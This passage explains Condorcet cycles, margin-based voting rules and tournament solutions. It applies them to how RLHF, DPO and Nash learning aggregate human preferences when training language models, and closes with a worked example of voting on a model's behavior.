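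Ranked elections are still uncommon at the national level, so Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries. They converted respondents' ratings of up to nine parties or candidates, given on an 11-point scale, into rankings. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle at the top, and only one of the 41 presidential elections did, Peru's in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they weighted respondents to correct for underrepresented groups.

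Cycles lower down were almost as rare. Of the 8,099 groups of three parties or candidates, five formed a cycle. Liu and colleagues had estimated that about 6 percent of all the ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three options produce a cycle. At that rate, nearly 500 of the groups would have formed one.

Barbaro and Kurella cite Desai and Kalandrakis (2025), who studied 196 parliamentary elections and found that every one had at least one party that no other party beat. Most had no party that strictly beat every other, which might suggest cycles at the top, but the cause was ties.

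### Why opinions matter more than numbers

A plausible explanation for the rarity of cycles in these elections is that voters' rankings are roughly *single-peaked*. Rankings are single-peaked when the options lie along a line, such as from left to right, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favorite in either direction. If rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the middle voter's favorite is a Condorcet winner. The middle voter and everyone to the right, who together are a majority, prefer it to any option further left, and the same holds in the other direction.

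Real voters do not fit this pattern exactly, but an approximate fit can be enough to prevent a cycle. In Barbaro and Kurella's data, people gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position, and they seldom ranked the party in the middle last. In a Dutch survey from 2017, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by only 15 respondents out of 938, and the VVD beat the GreenLeft by eight. Reversing both results would create a cycle, but this is less likely than the small margins suggest. Only about 5 percent of respondents held the ranking that would reverse both, with the GreenLeft first, the VVD second and D66 last. Changes in how many people hold the other rankings mostly cancel out or reverse just one of the results.

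In artificial elections with the same number of options, the structure of voters' opinions strongly affects whether there is a Condorcet winner. *Map of Elections* (2024) compares 480 generated elections with 100 options each, and 55 percent of them have a Condorcet winner. These include almost all the elections in which the voters can be lined up so that each pair of options changes order at most once along the line. Only one of the elections with purely random rankings has a Condorcet winner.

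Rankings from sources other than voters show a similar range. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, drew samples of 15 options and 30 rankings from sports results, music charts and other data. Of all the samples, 86 percent had a Condorcet winner, but only 37 percent did when the options were cities and each ranking used a different measure of the quality of life. A city that does well on one measure may do badly on another, so there is no common line on which to place the cities. Some samples may have lacked a winner because of ties, which can occur when the number of rankings is even.

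Even strong and predictable preferences can produce widespread cycles. If three people divide $100 and each cares only about their own share, two of them can improve on any division by taking money from the third. Evidence from party elections is therefore a poor guide to decisions of this kind.

It is also unclear how far it applies to people's judgments of AI responses. No published study appears to have measured how often majority preferences form cycles when people compare AI responses, although CoVal, a collection of people's rankings of model responses, contains suitable data. The theorems of Liu and colleagues show what would happen if opinions were close to random, but not whether they are. If people mostly agree on which responses are accurate and clear, a Condorcet winner should be common. If they differ in how they weigh tone, caution and politics, responses may be more like the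 cities.

The length of the menu matters most when opinion has little structure. With three voters and random rankings, a menu of three options lacks a Condorcet winner less than 6 percent of the time, while a menu of 10,000 lacks one about 97 percent of the time. A group that can easily generate options can therefore create cycles by admitting more of them. Shortening the menu would help, but it gives power to whoever makes the cut. When opinion follows a single line, the menu doesn't need to be shortened, because the middle voter's favorite wins however many options there are.

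## Ties, missing comparisons and the size of majorities

In a tournament, a win by one vote counts the same as a win by a thousand. Suppose 500 voters rank three options abc, 250 rank them bca and 251 rank them cab. Then a beats b by 751 to 250, b beats c by 750 to 251, and c beats a by 501 to 500. The three options form a cycle, so every tournament solution returns all of them, even though a would be the Condorcet winner if one voter who prefers c to a reversed that preference.

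### Should a narrow win count as much as a landslide?

The strongest argument against ignoring margins is that, without them, no majority, however large, can settle a three-way cycle. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, propose that a group should be able to make any chosen option the only winner by adding voters who enlarge the existing majorities without reversing any. A rule that uses only wins and losses, and treats all voters equally and all options equally, cannot meet this condition in such a cycle.

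The margins that tournament solutions ignore can carry a lot of information. Bernard Debord proved in 1987 that any pattern of margins can arise from some group of voters, provided that the margins are all odd or all even. Repeating McGarvey's method, with one extra voter for odd margins, produces such a group. According to *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025), almost every large political election produces a different margin for each pair of candidates. Equal margins, as in the running example, occur mainly in small groups.

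The usual defense of ignoring the size of majorities starts from May's theorem, which supports majority rule between two options even when the margin is one vote. Brandt and colleagues infer that a majority preference shows something fundamental about what the group prefers. But the theorem covers only two options, where no other majority can conflict with the narrow one.

Stability is a better defense. Suppose a rule follows the majority on pairs and chooses only a in the example above. Since the rule rejected b, stability requires that deleting b leave the choice unchanged. But without b, the rule must choose c, because the majority prefers c to a. Choosing two of the three options fails in the same way, because deleting the third leaves a pair with only one winner. A stable rule that follows the majority on pairs must therefore return all three options, whatever the margins.

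Holliday and Pacuit accept this consequence and reject stability as too strong. In their view, c should win if b never runs, but once b runs, the group has to reconcile three majorities and should give up the weakest. They require only that an option still win after a newcomer joins if it would win without the newcomer and also beats the newcomer. This requirement does not protect c, because b beats c.

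Whether to use margins depends on what the group needs. If it has to make a final decision, it must break the cycle somehow, and a one-vote margin is a better basis than a coin toss. But a group that wants a shortlist that doesn't depend on which rejected options were considered has good reason to ignore margins.

### Discarding the weakest wins

In the 15-voter profile used earlier to discuss maximal lotteries, a beats b by 7, b beats c by 5, and c beats a by 1. *Ranked pairs*, which Tideman proposed in 1987, works through the wins in order of size:

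1. Sort the wins from the largest margin to the smallest.
2. Go down the list and keep each win unless it would complete a cycle with wins already kept. Here the rule keeps the wins by 7 and 5 and drops c's win over a.
3. Choose the option at the top of the resulting order, which is abc. The winner is a.

*Split Cycle*, Holliday and Pacuit's own rule, looks at the cycles instead:

1. In every cycle, mark the win with the smallest margin, or all such wins if several are equal. The only cycle here is the one among a, b and c, and its weakest win is c's over a.
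2. Discard all the marked wins at once.
3. Choose every option that has no remaining loss. Again this is a.

At least one option is always undefeated, because removing at least one win from each cycle leaves no cycles among the remaining wins. If two options are not in a cycle together, any majority, however narrow, is enough for one to defeat the other. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (2022) includes this among the rule's axioms.

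The maximal lottery instead gives c the largest share. For a group that will decide once and keep to its decision, a is easier to defend, since its only loss is by a single vote.

The two rules can differ when there are more options. *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions* (Döring and Peters, 2024) gives an example in which each pair of options is compared ten times, as teams in a league might play each other ten times.

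| Winner | Loser | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | 8 |
| a | c | 6 |
| b | c | 6 |
| c | d | 4 |
| d | b | 4 |
| d | a | 2 |

In the cycle of b, c and d, the two wins by 4 tie as the weakest, so Split Cycle discards both. It also discards d's win over a, the weakest in the other two cycles. That leaves a and d without a loss, so the rule chooses both. Ranked pairs keeps the first three wins, and its choice then depends on which win by 4 it considers first. If it considers c's win over d first, it discards both of d's wins and chooses a. If it considers d's win over b first, it discards c's win over d, keeps d's win over a, and chooses d.

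Holliday and Pacuit proved that every ranked-pairs winner is also a Split Cycle winner, so Split Cycle is never more decisive. They object that ranked pairs often gains its extra decisiveness by dropping an option because of a newcomer that the option beats. In their simulated elections with random rankings, six or seven options, and 55 or 101 voters, this happened in about 85 percent of the cases where ranked pairs returned fewer options than Split Cycle.

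### The five sets with margins

Four of the five main sets have counterparts that use margins. De Donder and colleagues found them by describing each set in terms of the game between two parties, then replacing the scores of 1 and −1 with margins. In the table, one option *dominates* another if it beats that option and scores at least as well against every third option.

| Set | Description in the game | With margins, the set is |
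|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | Smallest set such that, for each outsider, some lottery over the members outscores it against every member | the same or smaller |
| Uncovered set | Options that no other option dominates | the same or larger |
| Minimal covering set | Smallest set in which some member dominates each outsider when the other outsiders are absent | the same or larger |
| Bipartisan set | Options in the equilibrium lottery | possibly disjoint from the original |

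The uncovered set and the minimal covering set reject fewer options when they take the size of majorities into account, because covering becomes harder. With margins, x covers y only if x beats y and its margin against every other option is at least as large as y's.

The weighted uncovered set can even include options that lose to a Condorcet winner. Suppose a beats b, c and d by 1 each, while b beats c, c beats d and d beats b by 5 each. Option a does not cover b, because b beats c by more than a does. Nor does a cover c or d, because c beats d, and d beats b, by more than a does. The weighted uncovered set therefore contains all four options, while the other three weighted sets contain only a.

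The weighted top cycle is more selective but harder to justify, and De Donder and colleagues concede that its definition has no obvious intuition behind it. In their six-option example, the two versions of the bipartisan set share no options, and neither do the weighted top cycle and the ordinary uncovered set. Taking margins into account can therefore lead to entirely different choices, rather than just narrowing the original set.

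### How many results would have to change

A group can also keep a tournament solution and report each chosen option's margin of victory, the number of results that must be reversed to remove it. *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2019) also gives each rejected option a margin, which is minus the number of reversals needed for it to be chosen.

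The earlier table of one-step and two-step routes gives the margin of victory for every option in the uncovered set. An option is uncovered as long as it has such a route to every rival. Routes to the same rival share no majority result, so cutting them all takes one reversal per route. An option's margin of victory is therefore the smallest number in its row, which is 2 for a and 1 for b, c and d in the running example.

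Option e has a margin of −1 because a is the only option to which it has no short route. It would gain one if it beat a, or if b beat a, since e beats b. A rejected option can therefore enter the set because of a result between two other options.

This ranks a first, then b, c and d together, and e last. Brill and colleagues proved that an option never ranks below one it covers, whether the margins are for the top cycle, the uncovered set, the Banks set or the Copeland set. But the two can tie.

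Reversing a few majority results is often enough to get a rejected option chosen. A single reversal can bring any option into the top cycle, because an outsider that beats one member can reach every other option through a chain of majority wins starting with that member. For the uncovered set and the Banks set, the number of reversals needed grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of options, and ten are always enough for 1,000 options. Being outside one of these sets is therefore weak evidence against an option if several of the results are doubtful.

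Reversals can also be weighted differently, for example by the number of votes needed to change each result. In the example with 1,001 voters, the top cycle contains all three options, but changing one vote would remove both b and c by making a the Condorcet winner. Removing a would require changing 250 votes so that c beats b. A group can keep the full shortlist and still see that a's place on it is far more secure. This answers much of the objection to ignoring margins while keeping the shortlist itself stable.

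### When pairs tie

With an even number of voters, or with voters who rank options equally, some pairs may have no winner. Brandt and colleagues warn that most tournament solutions can then be extended in several ways, none of them clearly right. The extensions can differ widely, as when four voters rank the options xyzw, yzxw, zwxy and wxyz. Option x beats y, y beats z, and z beats w, each by 3 to 1, and the other three pairs tie. Duggan uses this pattern to compare several of the sets below.

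| Set | Options chosen |
|---|---|
| Smith set | w, x, y, z |
| Schwartz set | x |
| Uncovered set, Gillies's version | w, x, z |
| Uncovered set, Bordes's version | x, y, z |
| Uncovered set, McKelvey's version | w, x, y, z |
| Essential set | x, z |

Without ties, the Smith set and the *Schwartz set* are both the top cycle. With ties, every member of the Smith set must still beat every outsider, while the Schwartz set requires only that no outsider beat a member. If several smallest sets meet this weaker condition, the Schwartz set is their union. Here x meets the weaker condition by itself because nothing beats it, but it cannot form a Smith set alone because it does not beat z or w.

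The three versions of the uncovered set all require an option to beat whatever it covers, but they treat ties differently:

- In Gillies's version, everything that beats the covering option must also beat the covered one. Nothing beats x, so x covers y.
- In Bordes's version, everything that beats or ties with the covering option must also beat or tie with the covered one. Every other option beats or ties with w, so z covers w. But x does not cover y, because z ties with x and loses to y.
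- McKelvey's version requires both conditions, and here no option covers another.

McKelvey's version of covering excludes the fewest options but has the best properties. Duggan gives a six-option case in which the Gillies and Bordes versions leave no option in common. With McKelvey's version there is still exactly one minimal covering set, whereas Gillies's can give several and Bordes's can give none. Ties can also remove resistance to near-copies. Berker and colleagues point out that a version based on Fishburn's work, which does not require the covering option to beat the covered one, violates even independence of clones.

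Ties also allow more than one maximal lottery. In the four-voter case, any lottery that gives x a probability of at least 1/2 and z the rest never loses on average. Bhaskar Dutta and Jean-François Laslier therefore proposed the *essential set*, which contains every option that has a positive probability in some maximal lottery. When there are no ties, the essential set is the same as the bipartisan set. It always lies inside the minimal covering set based on McKelvey's covering.

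In this case x looks like the best choice because it is the only option that never loses, but the Schwartz set is not always so persuasive. Holliday and Pacuit describe three options that form a cycle with equal margins, and a fourth that beats one of them and ties with the other two. The Schwartz set contains only the fourth option. Supporters of the two tied options could fairly object that no majority prefers the fourth to either of them. Split Cycle keeps the fourth option and the two it ties with, and rejects only the one it beats.

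### When nobody has compared some pairs

A hundred options make 4,950 pairs, so a group may have results for only some of those pairs. *Possible and Necessary Winners of Partial Tournaments* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2012) considers every way the missing results could turn out. An option is a *possible winner* if the rule chooses it in at least one of these cases, and a *necessary winner* if the rule chooses it in all of them.

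Suppose that in the running example, nobody has compared a with d or b with e.

| Missing results | Uncovered set |
|---|---|
| d beats a, e beats b | a, b, c, d |
| d beats a, b beats e | a, b, d |
| a beats d, with either result for b and e | a |

Options a, b, c and d are possible winners, and a is a necessary winner. The group can already reject e. If any uncovered option is acceptable, the group can choose a without making either missing comparison.

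Listing every completion soon becomes impractical, since twenty missing results allow more than a million. To test whether x is a possible winner under the uncovered set, Aziz and colleagues fill the gaps in its favor. They let x win all its missing comparisons, then let every option that x beats win its missing comparisons against the options that x does not beat. x is a possible winner if it then beats every other option either directly or through one intermediate option. To test whether x is a necessary winner, they fill the gaps against x and check the same condition.

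Both questions can also be answered quickly for the top cycle and the Copeland set, but they are computationally hard for ranked pairs. It is also computationally hard to decide whether a particular group of options could be the entire uncovered set.

If comparisons are missing because voters have ranked only some of the options, some completions of the tournament may be impossible, since each voter's preferences must form a single ranking. These tests may then list too many possible winners and too few necessary ones, but they never rule out an option that could still win. Taking the voters' incomplete rankings into account would give exact answers, but this is computationally hard for many rules.

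Treating a missing comparison as a tie is a riskier shortcut. If the group recorded a and d as tied in the example, nothing would beat a, and the Schwartz set would contain only a. The group would then reject d, even though a majority might prefer d to a.

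## What language-model training does with cyclic preferences

The usual way to train a language model on people's preferences is to give each response a score and reward the model for high-scoring responses. No set of scores can reproduce a majority cycle, so this method in effect replaces the tournament with a ranking. A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, uses pairwise comparisons directly and, in its pure form, leads to a maximal lottery.

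### How comparisons become scores

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has four steps:

1. The language model writes several responses to the same prompt.
2. People see two responses at a time and pick the one they prefer.
3. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, a second network that gives each response a single score.
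4. They train the language model to write responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

The third step usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*. It assumes that the share of people who prefer x to y depends only on the difference between their scores, r(x) and r(y):

share preferring x to y = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(x) − r(y))</sup>).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 1 for x predicts that 73 percent prefer it. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

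Liu and colleagues proved that scores can match every majority result if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, the responses fall in a single order, and numbering them in that order gives suitable scores. Checking groups of three is enough to detect a cycle, because any tournament with a longer cycle also contains a cycle of three.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

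An option's *Borda score* is the total number of votes it wins across all its pairwise comparisons. If every voter ranks n options, a first place is worth n − 1 points, a second place n − 2, and a last place 0. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem that the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by Borda score. The theorem has roots in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. It assumes complete data on every pair, a separate adjustable score for each response, and a best fit with finite scores.

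The proof starts from the best fit, where a small change in any one score brings no improvement. Each response's predicted average share of votes must then equal its actual average share. If we count each response's comparison with itself as an even split, all responses face the same set of opponents, so the predicted average rises with the score. Of any two responses, the one with the higher actual average must therefore have the higher score.

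A reward model can rank a Condorcet winner second. Suppose three voters rank three responses in the order abc and two rank them bca. Response a is the Condorcet winner because it beats both b and c by 3 to 2, but the model can rank b first because b beats c by 5 to 0.

| Response | Votes against the other two | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 against b, 3 against c | 6 |
| b | 2 against a, 5 against c | 7 |
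| c | 2 against a, 0 against b | 2 |

The reward model ranks b first. There is no cycle here, so some scores would match all three majorities, but the Bradley–Terry fit produces different ones because it gives so much weight to b's unanimous win over c.

Responses b and c are also next to each other in all five rankings, which makes them near-copies. Without c, a would beat b by 3 to 2 and get the higher score. Adding c makes b the winner, even though every voter ranks c below b. Tideman's school election was similar, in that he won by nominating his opponent's best friend. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies are common when a language model generates the responses, since it can word the same answer in many ways. They describe a repair that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbors. How the repair measures similarity can affect the ranking.

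Some developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label. Halpern and colleagues note that the fitted scores then rank responses by their number of wins, which is the Copeland ranking. In the example, response a now comes first with two wins. This ranking always puts a Condorcet winner first, but otherwise, like the Copeland set, it can change when near-copies of a response are added.

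Neither version resolves the running example convincingly.

| Option | Borda score | Wins | Fitted score | Probability in the maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 | 3 | 0.27 | 1/3 |
| b | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| c | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| e | 5 | 1 | −0.27 | 0 |

Borda and Copeland both pick a, although d beats a. This alone is a weak objection, since every option in the example loses to another. The bigger problem is that the scores predict that 57 percent of people prefer a to d, when only one voter in three does. Fitting the scores to majority labels raises the prediction to 71 percent.

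The last step of training then magnifies small differences in score. The ideal result gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e<sup>r/β</sup>, where β is the weight of the penalty. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, show that direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same ideal result. With DPO's default β of 0.1 and five equally likely responses at the start, a one-vote lead in the Borda count is enough to raise option a's probability to 83 percent.

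Real reward models use one network to score every response to every prompt, so they cannot adjust each response's score independently. As a result, even the guarantee of unanimity can fail. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, the best fit can rank y above x even though every rater prefers x. The weights that best fit the other comparisons may favor y.

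### Training without scores

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. Two versions of the language model then play a game in which each writes a response and is scored by the predicted share of people who prefer its response to the other's. The goal of training is to find a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average.

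This is the game behind maximal lotteries, with payoffs on a different scale. If a share P of the voters prefers x to y, the margin is 2P − 1 times the number of voters, so scoring by shares and scoring by margins lead to the same equilibrium. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that the equilibrium is a maximal lottery if there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The result still holds when some people are indifferent, as long as they pick at random. Nobody can list every response a language model might write, so developers approximate the equilibrium by training the model against its own output.

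Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared RLHF with a self-play method of this kind on Gemma 2, a small open language model. They asked it to pick a favorite from three colors and trained it on 2,048 simulated comparisons from groups with known rankings. In the table, a, b and c are the colors.

| Simulated voters | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Three abc, two bca | almost always b | almost always a |
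| The same voters without c | almost always a | almost always a |
| A three-way cycle | one color every time | each color about a third of the time |

All three colors in the cycle have equal Borda scores, so chance differences in training decided which color RLHF produced. The experiment used one-word answers and simulated voters, so it mainly confirms that the theory holds for a real network.

Another argument for Nash learning does not depend on cycles. Suppose each response gives each person some benefit between 0 and 1, and people choose the better of two responses more reliably when the difference in benefit is larger. Choices alone do not always show which response has the highest average benefit. Halpern and colleagues report that when choices are very reliable, the maximal lottery has the best worst-case guarantee of any method that sees one anonymous comparison per person. In the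 worst case, the Borda winner falls short of the best average benefit by a factor at least about twice as large as the maximal lottery's.

### When training stays inside the Smith set

Liu and colleagues proved that without ties, Nash learning never gives probability to a response outside the Smith set, which is then the same as the top cycle. A method with this property is called *Smith consistent*. It may also give no probability to some responses inside the set. In the running example, the Smith set contains all five options, but the lottery gives probability to only three.

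Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked which other payoffs would keep training inside the Smith set. Let t be the share of people who prefer the first player's response, and let Ψ(t) be that player's payoff. If no two responses tie and Ψ is continuous at 1/2, the game is Smith consistent if and only if

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) whenever t < 1/2.

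The first condition puts the two players in the same position. Relative to a tie, a response gains exactly as much from a win as its opponent loses. The second condition makes every loss worse than a tie. The payoff need not rise steadily with the size of the majority.

To see why these conditions are enough, suppose an equilibrium lottery gave some probability to responses outside the Smith set. If it gave them all the probability, any response in the set would beat it. Otherwise, we can form a new lottery by removing the responses outside the set and scaling up the remaining probabilities. The new lottery ties with the part of the old one inside the set, because the game is symmetric, and beats the part outside. It therefore beats the old lottery on average, which is impossible if the old one was in equilibrium.

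Without symmetry, training can favor a response that loses to every other. Shi and colleagues consider three responses in a cycle and a fourth that narrowly loses to all of them. Suppose a tie scores 0, a win in the cycle scores 1, a loss in the cycle scores −2, and each of the fourth response's narrow losses scores −0.1. Against an equal mixture of the three, each member of the cycle averages (0 + 1 − 2)/3 = −1/3, while the fourth response averages −0.1. The first player's best strategy is then to choose the fourth response every time.

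This matters in practice because a preference model may give inconsistent answers when the order of the two responses is switched. If it predicts that 60 percent prefer x to y, it should predict that 40 percent prefer y to x. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use do not guarantee this. Averaging the predictions for the two orders would restore the symmetry, but the model would still have to predict correctly which response in each pair the majority prefers.

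A payoff of 1 for any win and −1 for any loss is also Smith consistent, although it jumps where the share crosses 1/2. The game with this payoff defines the bipartisan set, so a developer could in principle train toward that set by rounding each predicted share to a win or a loss. Predicting the wrong winner in a close pair would then change the payoff as much as predicting the wrong winner in a landslide.

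Rounding would also have the advantage of keeping a maximal lottery fixed until a majority reverses. *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that without rounding, a small change in the mix of raters can move the lottery even if no majority changes direction. In the paper's example, one group of users prefers the first of three AI models to both others, and a second group's preferences form a cycle. If the first group grows from nothing to 40 percent of users, the cycle remains, but the lottery's probability of choosing the second model falls from 33 percent to 9 percent. With rounded payoffs, it would stay at 33 percent.

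### The pull of the starting model

In practice Nash learning also includes a penalty for departing from the starting model, which keeps the result away from the pure lottery. Let τ be the weight of the penalty and ρ(x) the starting probability of response x. Holliday and colleagues write the equilibrium π as

π(x) proportional to ρ(x) e<sup>m(x)/(2τ)</sup>,

where m(x) is x's average margin against responses drawn from π, as a fraction of the raters. As τ shrinks toward zero, the equilibrium approaches a maximal lottery. With any positive τ, every response that had some probability at the start keeps some, including responses outside the Smith set. The table applies the formula to the running example, with all five options equally likely at the start.

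| Penalty weight τ | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 30% | 20% | 17% | 22% | 11% |
| 0.008 | 33% | 33% | 0.03% | 33% | 0.03% |
| no penalty | 33% | 33% | 0 | 33% | 0 |

Real starting models give some responses much higher probability than others. With only two responses, the formula multiplies the starting odds of the majority's choice by e<sup>m/(2τ)</sup>, where m is its margin over the other. When τ is 0.008, a majority of 9 to 8 multiplies the odds by about 40. For one prompt that Holliday and colleagues examined, the starting model Mistral Nemo was almost 10<sup>14</sup> times as likely to write one response as another. If these were the only two, the less likely response would need the support of about 76 percent of raters to become equally likely. A narrow majority can therefore have almost no effect on what the model writes.

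### Losing probability by gaining support

Maximal lotteries can lower an option's probability when a voter moves it up, and Nash learning can do the same unless the penalty is strong enough. Holliday and colleagues proved that if every rater ranks the responses, with or without ties, this failure can occur exactly when the penalty's strength, τ, is below 1/8. If raters may also give incomplete or inconsistent comparisons, the threshold rises to 3/8. A strong penalty limits how much the other responses' probabilities can shift in reaction, so the shift cannot outweigh the direct benefit of the extra support.

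"Nash Learning from Human Feedback," the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the method, reports results for a τ of 0.008, about one sixteenth of the lower threshold. Raising τ to 1/8 would fix the problem, but it would leave option e with 11 percent in the running example, and with two responses even a unanimous preference would multiply the starting odds by only 55.

To find out how often such failures occur with real preferences, Holliday and colleagues used OpenAI's CoVal dataset, which contains 1,399 profiles. Each profile has four responses to a prompt, ranked by an average of about 17 raters. They took starting probabilities from Mistral Nemo and two versions of Qwen, then calculated the ideal result of each training method.

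In one profile, a rater who ranked a response higher would have lowered its probability from 59 to 45 percent. The same failure can occur even when the starting model makes all responses equally likely. In another profile, with four such responses, the probability fell from 73 to 53 percent.

DPO does not fail in this way at any setting. But both methods can fail a related test, which requires that adding a rater who ranks a response first should not lower its probability, and adding one who ranks it last should not raise it. In an extreme case under DPO, adding a rater who ranked a response last raised its probability from 7 percent to almost 100 percent.

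The table shows how often failures of at least one percentage point occurred. It includes only profiles in which a single rater could change some response's probability by that much. There were between 13 and 332 such profiles, depending on the method and settings.

| Failure | Method | Share of these profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a response up lowers its probability, or moving it down raises it | Nash learning, τ = 0.01 | about 5% |
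| The same | Nash learning, τ = 0.1 | 0% |
| A new rater's first or last place has the wrong effect | Nash learning | up to about 18% |
| The same | DPO, β = 0.1 | about 14–20% |
| The same | DPO, β = 0.5 | up to about 22% |

The first failure is rare in the dataset as a whole, since five percent of at most 332 profiles is at most about 17 of the 1,399. Holliday and colleagues reply that this rarity is hardly reassuring if the only reason for it is that one rater seldom matters. The typical failure moved the probability by 5 to 10 percentage points, which is a lot for a single rater.

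More commonly, the order of training can affect the result of Nash learning. Developers often train in stages, starting each stage from the result of the previous one. Holliday and colleagues split the raters for a prompt into two groups and compared the results of training on the groups in each order. At a τ of 0.01, at least 18 to 21 percent of all profiles had a split for which the order changed the result by a percentage point or more. In half of these profiles, the order could shift at least 35 percentage points of probability from some responses to others. In one case, reversing the order changed which response the model would almost certainly give. The order does not affect the ideal result of DPO.

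Holliday and colleagues also trained the models on CoVal profiles to see whether actual training follows the formulas. DPO matched them closely. Nash learning usually did too, but the starting model almost never wrote some of the responses that raters strongly supported, and training sometimes missed these as a result. The probability went instead to a response that had been more likely from the start.

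## Which set could justify a choice of AI behavior

The training methods above settle disagreements inside an optimization that few people ever see. A developer could instead put a short menu of behaviors to a vote. Suppose the developer has to decide how a model should respond when users ask whether assisted dying should be legal, and the menu is as follows:

- a: set out the arguments on both sides and give no opinion
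- b: set out both sides, then give an opinion
- c: give an opinion straight away and defend it
- d: decline to discuss the matter and point to outside sources
- e: ask for the user's own view and test it with questions

Three groups of equal size vote. Group 1 wants information and ranks the behaviors abcde. Group 2 doesn't want a model to influence anyone's opinion and ranks them daebc. Group 3 wants someone to argue with and ranks them cebda. Group 3 puts the neutral summary (a) last because it prefers a quick refusal to a long answer that takes no position.

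These rankings are the same as in the running example, so we already know the five sets. Group 3 is the only group whose favorite is missing from at least one set, and the table shows the reason a developer could give that group.

| Set | Leaves out | Reason the developer could give group 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | nothing | none needed |
| Uncovered set | e | Most people prefer a to e, and a also beats b, the only behavior that e beats. |
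| Banks set | e | No order of amendment votes would lead foresighted voters to e. |
| Minimal covering set | c, e | Most people prefer b to c, and b also beats d, the only behavior on the shortlist that c beats. |
| Bipartisan set | c, e | c loses to two of the three behaviors on the shortlist, and so does e. |

Group 3 has grounds for complaint under the last two sets. The shortlist of a, b and d contains the first, second and fourth choices of both other groups, but only the bottom three choices of group 3. Group 3 could also point out that c beats e, while b loses to e. The developer can reply that beating e should not count because e is not on the shortlist. That is reasonable, but it will not persuade a group that ranks e second.

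It is unclear whether the options should be descriptions of behavior. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists other possibilities, including a few sampled responses, every possible response, and probability distributions over responses. What counts as an option matters because some weaknesses of the five sets appear only when there are very many options.

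### Unanimity, paraphrases and deleted behaviors

A developer could not defend choosing a behavior that every group ranks below the same alternative. Only the top cycle can include such a behavior. It does not in the assisted-dying case, where every result is 2 to 1.

Ordinary reward models can fail even the seemingly easy test of ranking one response above another when every voter prefers it. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. In one of their cases, two principles agree about only one pair of responses, and the reward model that best fits all the comparisons ranks that pair in the opposite order. The two responses have almost identical features, so misjudging them adds little to the total error, and the disputed pairs determine the fit. This failure was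 already known for scores that are weighted sums of features. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that it also occurs with polynomials of any fixed degree and with some simple neural networks.

The top cycle can include an option that every voter ranks below some other option. This defect may be tolerable in a poll of thousands, where unanimity is rare, but it is serious when the voters are only three groups or three principles.

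Near-copies are a bigger practical worry. All the sets except the top cycle are composition-consistent, so adding a copy that every voter ranks next to the original doesn't affect which other options they choose. Suppose someone adds a′, a rewording of a. Every group ranks it next to a, and groups 1 and 2 prefer the original wording. The four smaller sets do not change, but the top cycle adds a′.

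Real paraphrases are less tidy, so suppose group 3 ranks the new wording one place higher, just above d. Now a′ beats b, c, d and e, and loses only to a. It covers both b and c, and all four smaller sets become a, a′ and d. This one-place change by a single group removes b from every set except the top cycle.

Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, studied such imperfect copies under three other voting rules, including ranked pairs. All three resist perfect copies, but with four or more options none of them resists imperfect ones in general, however close the copies are. But in actual votes from Scottish local elections, figure-skating scores and small deliberating juries, the closer two options were, the less likely removing one was to change the result. Unlike rules based on full rankings, the tournament sets are also unaffected when a few voters rank two wordings far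 apart, provided that no majority result changes. Composition-consistency is therefore worth having, but it does not replace merging obvious paraphrases before the vote.

The sets divide differently when a rejected behavior is deleted. Suppose the developer drops e before launch because it annoys test users. Under the uncovered set and the Banks set, this would also eliminate c, group 3's favorite. The other three sets are stable, so deleting a rejected behavior never changes which of the remaining behaviors they select.

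This test deserves a lot of weight when one company writes the menu, but less when an independent body fixes the menu in advance, because then nobody can delete e. Group 3 might then prefer the uncovered set, which keeps its favorite in contention.

### Thousands of candidates

If the options are sampled responses instead of described behaviors, there may be thousands of them. If opinions are also as random as in Berchenko and Liu's model, the top cycle is nearly useless. With the Banks set, a developer could not reliably tell someone whether their favorite response had been rejected, because checking whether a particular response is in the set may take too long. The other three sets remain practical.

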